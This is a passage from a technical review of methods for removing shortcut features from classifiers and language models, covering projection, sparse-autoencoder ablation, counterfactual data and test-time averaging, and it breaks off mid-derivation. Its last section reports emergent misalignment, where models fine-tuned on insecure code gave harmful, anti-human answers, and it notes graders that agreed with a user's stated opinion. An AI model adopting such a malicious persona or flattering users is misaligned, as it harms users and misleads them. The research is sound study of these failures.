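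The core feature still ranks the birds correctly in this example, but the decision threshold is in the wrong place. Setting $s$ to 0 would fix this. A deep network may have no such value, because its later layers are non-linear and were never trained on representations with the background held constant. Fine-tuning those layers on the projected representations lets them adjust. In the example, fine-tuning only needs to add 3 to the score. The fine-tuning data can have the original skew if the projection has left no other trace of the background for the layers to learn.

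### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC, another member of the same family, leaves the representation as it is and trains the later layers to ignore $v$. If $f(h)$ is the class score, its loss has the form

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(h_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big(v\cdot\nabla_h f(h_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

The product $v\cdot\nabla_h f$ is the rate at which the score changes as the representation moves along $v$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes this sensitivity relative to classification errors. At $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary fine-tuning, and as $\lambda$ grows, training reduces the sensitivity further but fits the labels less closely.

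With a single linear layer, the gradient is the weight vector $w$ and the penalty becomes $\lambda(w\cdot v)^2$. Write $a=w\cdot v$ for the layer's reliance on the shortcut, and suppose the classification loss behaves like $\tfrac12(a-3)^2$, so that ordinary training would settle at $a=3$. Adding the penalty moves the minimum to

$$a=\frac{3}{1+2\lambda},$$

which is 1 for $\lambda=1$ and about 0.14 for $\lambda=10$. The reliance shrinks but never reaches zero, whereas projection removes it completely. On the other hand, the layers adapt while the penalty is acting on them, so the threshold has a chance to move too.

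The penalty can also miss reliance on the shortcut, because a derivative only describes the effect of small changes. A non-linear network's score could be flat around typical land and water backgrounds but change steeply between them, where there are no training images. The penalty would then be close to zero even though changing the background changed the answer. It's also safest to freeze the layers before $h$, because if they keep training, the shortcut can shift to a new direction while the penalty still applies to the old one.

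### Switching off sparse autoencoder features

The methods above need someone to name the shortcut and provide examples with and without it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method that starts instead from the features a classifier uses and asks a person which of them are irrelevant. They call it SHIFT, and it relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as

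$$h=\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i+b+\varepsilon(h),$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(h)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon(h)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, so only a few features are active for any input. Switching off, or ablating, feature $j$ means subtracting $f_j(h)\,d_j$. Unlike a projection, this has no effect on inputs where the feature is inactive.

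Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and Group DRO or Deep Feature Reweighting would have had no minority examples to work with. SHIFT then took these steps:

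1. Find the features that affect the classifier's answers. The autoencoders covered the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the main stream of activations in every layer. Testing each feature separately would have taken too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting it to zero from gradients at ten points between zero and its actual activation. The features with the largest effects formed a circuit of 67.
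2. Judge each feature by hand. They looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and at the words whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, with the features still switched off.

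The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentage of biographies for which the classifier chose the correct profession and the percentage for which it chose the profession associated with the person's gender in training. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on the second measure.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
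|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT before retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT after retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retraining result is the most informative. When the classifier was retrained on data in which gender perfectly predicted the label, its agreement with gender fell slightly, so the ablation must have removed most of the gender information that the classifier could readily use. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was within 3 points of that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

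Marks and colleagues also tried ablating neurons, to test whether the autoencoders were needed. They first tried to judge individual neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then used the balanced, labelled data to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with the help of this data, ablating neurons gave a worst-group accuracy of only 41.5%.

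Marks and colleagues write that features chosen by human judgement performed as well as those chosen with gender labels, but this holds only for profession accuracy. In the worst group, accuracy was 13 points higher with human judgement. A feature can contribute strongly to predicting gender and still carry information about the profession. A person may notice that information, but ranking features by their effect on gender prediction doesn't measure it.

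The experiment is weaker evidence that people can find a shortcut nobody suspects. The people who judged the features had designed the dataset around gender, and gendered words are easy to recognise. The experiment also covers only one small model and one pair of professions.

### A score for removal

To compare many autoencoders, someone would have to repeat the manual step for each one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it. They rank each feature by

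$$I_j=(d_j\cdot p)\,(\bar f_j^{\,+}-\bar f_j^{\,-}),$$

where $p$ is the weight vector of a linear classifier and the bracket is the difference between the feature's average activation on the two classes. A feature ranks highly if its direction moves the classifier's score and its activation differs between the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, then judged what the top features represented. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession).

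A cheaper version skips the judge and ranks features by their effect on a classifier trained to predict the shortcut itself. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use this version in a set of eight tests for autoencoders. Their spurious-correlation-removal score is

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

All three accuracies are for the intended label on balanced data. $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy of the classifier trained on skewed data, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is the accuracy of the same classifier after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means ablation didn't improve accuracy, and 1 means it raised accuracy to $A_{\text{oracle}}$.

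For SHIFT before retraining, the table above gives

$$S=\frac{88.5-61.9}{93.0-61.9}=\frac{26.6}{31.1}\approx0.86 .$$

The ablated neurons score 0.44. The features chosen with gender labels also score 0.86 because their profession accuracy matches SHIFT's, though their worst-group accuracy is 13 points lower. So accuracy for one group can lag after ablation without lowering the score.

SAEBench calculates the score on four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the shortcut. For its main results, it ablates 20 features. It chooses them using labels for the shortcut, so the score measures whether an autoencoder has concentrated the shortcut in a few features, not whether a person could have found those features.

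Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders on two language models. The best type on Gemma-2-2B was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together in nested sets. Most other types scored worse as the number of available features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split one concept into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. The pattern persisted when they varied the number of ablated features.

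A related problem, called feature absorption, may make the removal incomplete. When one concept implies another, an autoencoder can activate fewer features by using the narrower concept's feature to represent both. A feature for female gender might then stay inactive on the word "actress" because a separate feature for actresses already encodes the gender. Ablating the gender feature would leave that word's gender information intact.

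The ranking of autoencoders also depends on the language model. The Matryoshka type had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to weaker representations of concepts such as professions. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the benefit of another design also varied by model. They force each feature's input and output directions to have an inner product of one, which nearly eliminates features that never activate. This improved the removal score on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, it was slightly worse than standard training when about 110 features or fewer were active at a time, and better when more were active. They attribute the growing advantage to greater selectivity, but having more active features would make the autoencoder less selective, so the cause is unclear.

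### When the autoencoder lacks the right features

Ablating an autoencoder's features can't remove a concept the autoencoder hasn't learned. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, between 1% and 15% of the activation variance remained in the error term $\varepsilon(h)$, where nobody can inspect or ablate it feature by feature. Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing, because omitting them adds little to the average reconstruction error.

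Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, addressed this by fine-tuning general autoencoders on text close to the task. They used five biographies as a starting point to retrieve 8 million tokens (words and word pieces) of this text. After fine-tuning, they repeated the Bias in Bios experiment. The "cut-down" autoencoders keep only an eighth of the original features, to imitate an autoencoder with serious gaps. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

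| Autoencoders | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Fine-tuned on related text | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut down | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Cut down, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The 12.5-point gain in the first column is hard to interpret. Muhamed and colleagues say they chose features using gender labels from the balanced data, trying between 1 and 200 features. But all the figures in their row for general autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained by selecting features by human judgement. If they took that row from the earlier work, the rows being compared differ in selection method as well as autoencoder. After retraining, the difference is only half a point.

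The results for the cut-down autoencoders are more convincing because both rows are new. With features missing, the retrained classifier still matched gender 68.8% of the time. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on related text lowered this to 52.1%. A poor autoencoder can therefore leave most of the problem in place, even after the classifier is retrained.

### Ablation in image models

Results vary much more on images. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on each layer of CLIP's image network. They ablated every feature whose average activation on images with the shortcut exceeded its average on images without it by some threshold, which they tuned on a validation set. In their version of CelebA, the label is gender and the shortcut is blond hair, the reverse of the usual setup.

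At the best layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11% on CelebA and from 22.43% to 24.61% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy rose slightly too. Ablating CLIP's own neurons in the same way gave at most 78.89% on CelebA and no improvement on Waterbirds. These gains are small. The CelebA percentages fit a worst group of 180 images, in which case the model classified six more faces correctly after ablation. Joseph and colleagues report the best autoencoder for each layer, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen one autoencoder in advance.

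The gains were larger when Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, with worst-group accuracy reaching 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. The best layers were earlier for Waterbirds than for CelebA. The researchers suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds mix with other features as they pass through the network, while local features such as hair colour separate better in later layers.

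Ablation worked better against written words. CLIP often labels a photograph by text written on it, such as the word "tiger" on a picture of something else. Ablating 495 of the last layer's 49,152 features raised accuracy on three collections of such images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 points. Text is a distinctive visual pattern that is seldom part of the object, so it is probably easier to isolate than a lake behind a duck.

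*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper by Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, reports much larger gains on Waterbirds. They trained an autoencoder on the representation just before the last layer, measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with the shortcut in a small labelled set, and switched off the 1% of features with the highest correlations. They left the classifier unchanged. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method with that of Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) when 25 or 200 labelled images are available from each group. ISIC is the collection of skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches.

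| Dataset and network | No correction | DFR, 25 | Ablation, 25 | DFR, 200 | Ablation, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

With ResNet-50, ablation worked almost as well with 25 labeled images per group (100 in total) as with 200 per group, and it raised average accuracy with equal group weights from 82.7% to 90.8% on Waterbirds. Ablation needs less data than DFR because it only has to rank the features, while DFR has to fit a whole new last layer. With the same 100 images, DFR lowered worst-group accuracy on ISIC below that of the uncorrected model.

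With AlexNet, a much older network, ablation did much worse than DFR on Waterbirds, and on ISIC it did better only when there were fewer labels. More labels can't help ablation if the features mix the bird with the background, but DFR can still combine the features so that the background partly cancels out.

With ResNet-50, accuracy stayed roughly level until Ahsan and colleagues had switched off more than 70% of the autoencoder's features. They interpret this as a sign of stable separation between the shortcut and the core feature. It could also mean that most of the features hardly affect the classifier, in which case the plateau would be weak evidence of separation.

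### What if the two features overlap?

Let $u$ be the direction of the core feature and $v$ that of the shortcut, both of length 1, and suppose they meet at 60 degrees. Then $u\cdot v=\cos 60^\circ=0.5$, and projecting out $v$ turns the core direction into

$$u'=u-0.5\,v,\qquad \lVert u'\rVert^2=1-2(0.5)(0.5)+0.25=0.75 .$$

The projection keeps 75% of the core feature's squared length. In general, it keeps a fraction $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the core and shortcut directions, so it keeps all of the squared length at 90 degrees but only a quarter at 30 degrees.

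How much accuracy the projection loses depends on the noise. Suppose the core feature is $+1$ or $-1$ along $u$, and the noise in every direction has a standard deviation of 0.5. If there were no shortcut, a classifier using only the core feature would be right 97.7% of the time. The projection shortens the signal to $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$ but leaves the noise the same, so accuracy falls to 95.8%. If the core and shortcut directions were 30 degrees apart, it would fall to 84.1%.

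Choosing a better last layer can't avoid this loss if the classifier must ignore the shortcut completely. A linear classifier with weights $w$ is unaffected by the shortcut only if $w\cdot v=0$, and then it also can't use the part of $u$ that lies along $v$. A method that tolerates some reliance on the shortcut, such as RR-ClArC with a moderate $\lambda$, can keep more of the core feature.

A second problem is that $v$ has to be estimated from data, whereas this calculation takes it as known. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to detect a concept is likely to use other features too, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the direction that the classifier learned may then leave part of the concept in place. In the worst case, it destroys the features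 that the task needs.

Data with the same skew as Waterbirds shows how this happens, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Let one coordinate be the bird, $x_1=c+\text{noise}$, and the other the background, $x_2=s+\text{noise}$, where $c$ and $s$ are $+1$ or $-1$ and agree in 95% of the images. The noise again has a standard deviation of 0.5, and both kinds of bird are equally common. The background can be predicted from $x_2$, but also quite well from $x_1$, because waterbirds usually appear over water. A linear discriminant weights each coordinate by the difference between its means divided by its variance within a background:

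$$w_1=\frac{1.8}{0.19+0.25}\approx4.1,\qquad w_2=\frac{2}{0.25}=8$$

This direction is 27 degrees away from the true background direction. Projecting it out deletes 21% of the bird feature's squared length and leaves 21% of the background's. The one remaining coordinate still partly predicts the background, so INLP would train another classifier and delete that coordinate too, leaving nothing of the representation.

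LEACE avoids the repeated deletions, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how well someone trained a classifier. That answers the objection that removal may be incomplete, at least for linear information. But it doesn't protect the core feature. On the same skewed data, $\delta$ is proportional to $(0.9,\,1)$, and the only information that LEACE leaves is proportional to

$$x_1-0.9\,x_2 .$$

In majority images, where bird and background agree, the signal in this coordinate is 0.1, compared with 1.9 in minority images. Classifying birds by the coordinate's sign would be right for about 56% of majority images and 99.8% of minority images, so the majority groups would now have the lowest accuracy. LEACE worked as intended, but because the bird was itself evidence about the background, removing all linear evidence of the background also removed most of the information about the bird.

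This can be fixed by estimating the direction from data in which the label is uncorrelated with the background. With balanced groups, $\delta$ points exactly along $x_2$, so LEACE leaves $x_1$ intact and accuracy is 97.7% in every group. Comparing waterbirds over water with waterbirds over land would give the same direction, since the kind of bird doesn't vary. Ahsan and colleagues did something similar by computing their correlations from labelled images of only one class. With ResNet-50 and 25 images from each of two groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.8%, compared with 83.3% when they used all four groups.

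This requires some minority examples, though perhaps only a few dozen. SHIFT can work without them because a person decides which features to remove, but the same overlap can occur within a single feature. For example, a feature that responds to the phrase "she trained as a midwife" contains evidence about both gender and profession, so switching it off removes both.

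## Can counterfactual examples break the correlation?

A person editing text can separate two attributes that a model's internal feature combines. For example, changing "she trained as a midwife" to "he trained as a midwife" changes the gender but not the profession. Adding this counterfactual example to the training data under the same label makes gender a worse predictor of profession.

Adding a copy of every Waterbirds training image with the other background and the same label would put 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds over each background, so the background would no longer predict the label. Adding copies that keep the background but switch the bird and the label would also work, giving 3,554 birds of each kind over land and 1,241 of each kind over water. The second edit has a practical advantage because the editor needs to know only what the label means, not what the shortcut is.

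### Text edited by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used this second kind of edit. They paid online workers $0.65 per revision to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes. The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews for a linear classifier (a support vector machine on word counts) and for BERT.

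| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It had given large weights to words such as "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative), which workers had no reason to change. In the combined data, these words appear about equally often with both labels, so they no longer predict the label. BERT trained on the combined set scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews, but 3.6 to 5.1 points higher on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts.

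Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs for the inference task, changing either the first sentence or the second. A classifier that sees only the second sentence should do little better than guessing, which gives about 35% accuracy. Such a classifier reached 60.2% when trained on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% when trained on the same number drawn from the combined original and edited pairs. The edits therefore removed much of the shortcut in the second sentence.

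### Narrow edits create new cues

The benefit didn't carry over to MultiNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one RoBERTa model on the 8,300 combined pairs and another on 8,300 ordinary ones, and the first did no better there. The combined pairs also contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary ones, since each edited pair repeats most of its original.

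The model trained on edited data did worse on one test than a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs. The test appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which adds a negation without changing the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This fits word counts published by Kaushik and colleagues, in which "no" is among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they edited the second sentence to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

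Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that counterfactual examples can also teach a model to ignore core features that nobody edits. Suppose a first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and a worker changes the second sentence from "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". The verb now determines the label, while "two" appears with both labels and so looks as irrelevant as a shortcut. A model trained on many such pairs may miss that "the three children are eating" contradicts the first sentence.

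Their theoretical model makes this precise. The label shifts the averages of several noisy features, some core and some shortcut, and a linear regression predicts the label from them. The core features together carry as much signal as the shortcut, and the noise in each feature has variance 1. Let $a$ be the share of the core features' squared signal that the edits cover. The regression gives no weight to the shortcut, but also none to the unedited core features. On test data where the shortcut is uninformative, its mean squared distance from the ideal shortcut-free regression works out at

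$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

compared with $1/6$ for a regression on unedited data. Editing therefore does more harm than good when it covers less than half of the core signal. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77, which doesn't seem to follow from the model as they state it.

Joshi and He found the same pattern in real sentence pairs. RoBERTa trained only on edits that insert words reached 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. But on edits that add or remove a negation, it reached only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they included more types of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed.

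Language models can now do the editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a language model to change the first sentence of a pair as little as possible to make a given label correct, while leaving the second unchanged. The same second sentence then appears with different labels, so a model trained on these pairs can no longer predict the label from a negation in that sentence alone. Using a language model removes the labour cost of editing, but asking for minimal edits could still produce a narrow range of changes.

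### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Hand-editing photographs on this scale is impractical, and edits chosen without reference to the model may miss the shortcut it uses. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced, lets the biased classifier determine the edits. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. The method starts from a trained classifier and repeats these steps:

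1. For each training image, pick a different class. A diffusion model edits the image a little at a time until the classifier gives that class as its answer.
2. A teacher, ideally a person who knows the subject, compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the classifier fell for an irrelevant change. The edited image joins the training data under its original label.
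4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
5. Repeat the edits on validation images and record how often the teacher agrees that the class changed. Keep the version of the classifier with the highest agreement.

One test used celebrity faces with a copyright tag that was usually bolder on smiling people. Starting from an unsmiling face, the editor made the tag bolder and left the mouth unchanged, and the classifier changed its prediction to "smiling". The edited picture went into the training data as an unsmiling face with a bold tag, a minority example.

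The last step uses the teacher's agreement because validation data usually has the same skew as the training data, so ordinary validation accuracy would favour a classifier that uses the shortcut.

Bender and colleagues describe in their text how edits that really change the class are added under the new label, but their algorithm leaves these edits out. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also discards them, because they mostly fall into groups that are already large.

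### Starting from an empty minority group

If every smiling face has a bold tag and no other face does, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting can't work because they need minority examples and there are none. The concept-direction methods of the ClArC family fail too, because they need at least one class that appears both with and without the shortcut. CFKD creates the missing examples by editing images so that they cross the classifier's decision boundary. If the classifier relies on the tag, changing the tag is enough. In tests on the tagged faces and on artificial images of squares, Bender and colleagues found that CFKD still worked when the correlation was perfect.

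When the correlation is perfect, the training data can't show whether the intended label is "smiling" or "bold tag", so the classifier has to get that information from the teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the correlation. These experiments show that the classifier can learn without minority examples of its own, but the teacher had learned from them. A human teacher wouldn't need them. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a much weaker correlation and a single round of edits, and the classifier improved.

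CFKD also raised accuracy when there was no correlation to remove. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the teacher correcting other, unknown shortcuts. A teacher trained on more data might instead be passing on general knowledge of the task. Either way, not all of the method's gain comes from breaking the known correlation.

### What the method needs

Making useful counterfactual examples requires a good image editor. Bender and colleagues use SCE, which follows the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. While editing, SCE replaces the classifier with a smoother copy, because the original's gradient can produce noise-like changes that fool the network without revealing which features it relies on. SCE also limits each edit to one feature and blocks features it has already changed, so several edits of one image can expose several shortcuts.

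Weaker editors often failed. On tissue slides where the hospital was the shortcut, SCE raised accuracy, averaged equally across groups, from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three older editors gave 55.3% or lower. On the tagged faces, one of the older editors did about as well as SCE (79.4% against 79.6%). How good the editor must be therefore depends on the shortcut.

The teacher has to be reliable as well. When Bender and colleagues replaced it with random decisions, the classifier fell to chance. The 2023 paper argues that the method tolerates a teacher's mistakes as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. That seems right if all edited images join the training data, but not if only the rejected ones do. Suppose the teacher judges 5% of edits wrongly. At the start, when perhaps 90% of the edits change only the shortcut, fewer than 1% of the added images have a wrong label. Once the classifier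 has improved and only 10% of the edits change only the shortcut, the figure is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx32\%.$$

Later rounds therefore need a more careful teacher than early ones, or a limit on how many images they add.

The computation is heavy too. The method needs a diffusion model trained for the relevant kind of image, and each round requires a separate optimisation through that model for every image. With ten classes, covering every change of class would take nine edits per image. A human teacher would also have to judge hundreds or thousands of pairs per round.

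An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand. In one industrial dataset, a model was supposed to distinguish growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones by their layers of cells, but it used the follicle's size as a shortcut. The first counterfactual edits revealed this by changing the size. After the correction, the edits changed the cells instead.

### Averaging over edits without retraining

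Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model's weights alone and edit the inputs it receives in use. Suppose a language model grades a maths solution, and the user has added "I think this solution is correct". The method makes one version of the input for each possible opinion (correct, incorrect or unsure), runs the model on all of them, and averages the answers:

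$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M(\tau(x,s)),\qquad \sum_s w_s(x)=1 .$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the input with the shortcut set to $s$, and $M$ is the model's probability for the first of two classes. The user's actual opinion no longer matters as long as the weights $w_s$ do not depend on it, because the model receives the same set of inputs whichever opinion the user gave.

To find the best weights, Matton and colleagues assume that the model has learned the training probabilities exactly and that, within each class, the shortcut is independent of the core content. Write $f^*(x)$ for the probability of the first class given the core content alone. Then

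$$\log\frac{M(\tau(x,s))}{1-M(\tau(x,s))}=\log\frac{f^*(x)}{1-f^*(x)}+\lambda(s),\qquad \lambda(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)} .$$

Each shortcut value shifts the log-odds by a constant. For example, the content of a biography might make it 70% likely to be a paralegal's rather than an attorney's. If the two occupations were equally common in training, and 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys were women, the model would give a paralegal probability of 0.98 for the version about a woman and 0.11 for the version about a man. Averaging these with equal weights gives 0.54, which is lower than the correct 0.70. But the equal-weight average always ranks texts in the same order as $f^*$, because it rises whenever $f^*$ does.

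Matton and colleagues prove that the average equals $f^*$ when each shortcut value is weighted by its probability given the core content in the training data. In the example, the weights are 0.68 and 0.32, and the average is 0.70. They also state that the trained model and unlabelled test data are not generally enough to identify these weights. They do not prove this separately and observe only that the weights depend on the training distribution.

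The example shows why this is plausible. The same outputs, 0.98 and 0.11, could come from a model trained on data with more paralegals than attorneys, where women were 99.5% of the paralegals and 37% of the attorneys. Based on the content alone, the person would then be 94% likely to be a paralegal, and the best weights would be 0.96 and 0.04. We couldn't tell which of the two is right from test texts in which gender is unrelated to occupation.

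The model's own text probabilities can supply the weights, so that a version with twice the probability gets twice the weight. This requires the stronger assumptions that the model's text probabilities match the training data and that the edits differ in probability only because of the shortcut. The full method, Select-CTTA, uses unlabelled test inputs to check whether the shortcut is strong, whether nearly all the weight falls on one version, and whether the weights fit the model's class predictions. If any check fails, it uses equal weights.

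### How close does it come to balanced training?

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a strong shortcut. They trained on either the whole text or the label alone, and reversed the correlation in the test data. For the maths task, they replaced the opinion sentence. For the biographies, one language model changed the gender and another checked the result. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

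| Task and fine-tuning | AUROC, uncorrected | AUROC, Select-CTTA | AUROC, balanced data | Accuracy, Select-CTTA | Accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Biographies, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 59.7 | 57.1 |
| Maths, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 52.1 | 71.5 |

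On the biographies, averaging did about as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. On maths with label-only fine-tuning, it removed the influence of the opinion but left accuracy close to guessing. The models had probably learned little about grading solutions, because the opinion already predicted most labels. Editing the inputs can stop a model from using a shortcut, but it can't supply a core feature that the model never learned. With a weaker shortcut in the same setting, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.796, level with balanced training.

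The method also helped models without fine-tuning. On maths, when the stated opinion was usually wrong, averaging raised their AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609. The low initial score means they mostly agreed with the user before averaging.

Averaging requires the user to know the shortcut and all its values. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava's pattern-finding process could suggest candidates. Each prediction then takes one run of the model per value, plus the editing of the input. Averaging also lowers performance when the shortcut still holds. On maths solutions where the opinions were as reliable as in training, the models fine-tuned on the whole text had an AUROC of 0.961 uncorrected and 0.725 after averaging.

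## How are shortcuts kept out of fine-tuned language models?

Averaging over edited inputs works only for a shortcut that someone can find in the input and rewrite. A language model that writes free text can also learn a shortcut from its training responses. If the responses in a fine-tuning set share an incidental property, such as a persona or a political slant, the model may learn that property along with the task and show it on unrelated prompts.

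In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers with hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave more harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that promoted anti-human views. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

### Why the property spreads to other prompts

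Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace these correlations to how people collect the data. The instructions used to create the insecure-code dataset asked GPT-4o for subtle, hidden flaws, as if written by a malicious programmer. These instructions determined both the task (writing vulnerable code) and the writer's persona, so there is no minority group of examples in which one occurs without the other.

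Let $p$ stand for a persona, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The model's response probabilities are then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x).$$

Before fine-tuning, the probability of a persona $p$ given a prompt $x$, $P(p\mid x)$, depends on the prompt, so the model tends to answer a child's question and a question about software security in different personas. Raising the probability of the malicious persona lowers the training loss, and the loss doesn't penalize raising it on prompts unrelated to programming. If the persona's probability on a history question rises from 0.001 to 0.2, and the persona gives a harmful answer half the time, its harmful answers rise from 0.05% to 10% of all answers to that question.

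Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned on the same insecure code with an educational reason for requesting it. Emergent misalignment didn't appear, so the code alone can't explain the effect. But misalignment can also emerge when nobody has put a malicious persona into the data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Misaligned answers to other questions became more common, while similar data about popular tastes had no such effect. The model's own associations probably supplied part of the persona.

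### Ablating the concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes concept directions from the model's activations while it trains. It takes the directions from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Someone has to identify which of them represent the unwanted concept. Every training pass then projects out such a direction $v$, giving $h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $L$ that reaches the earlier layers is

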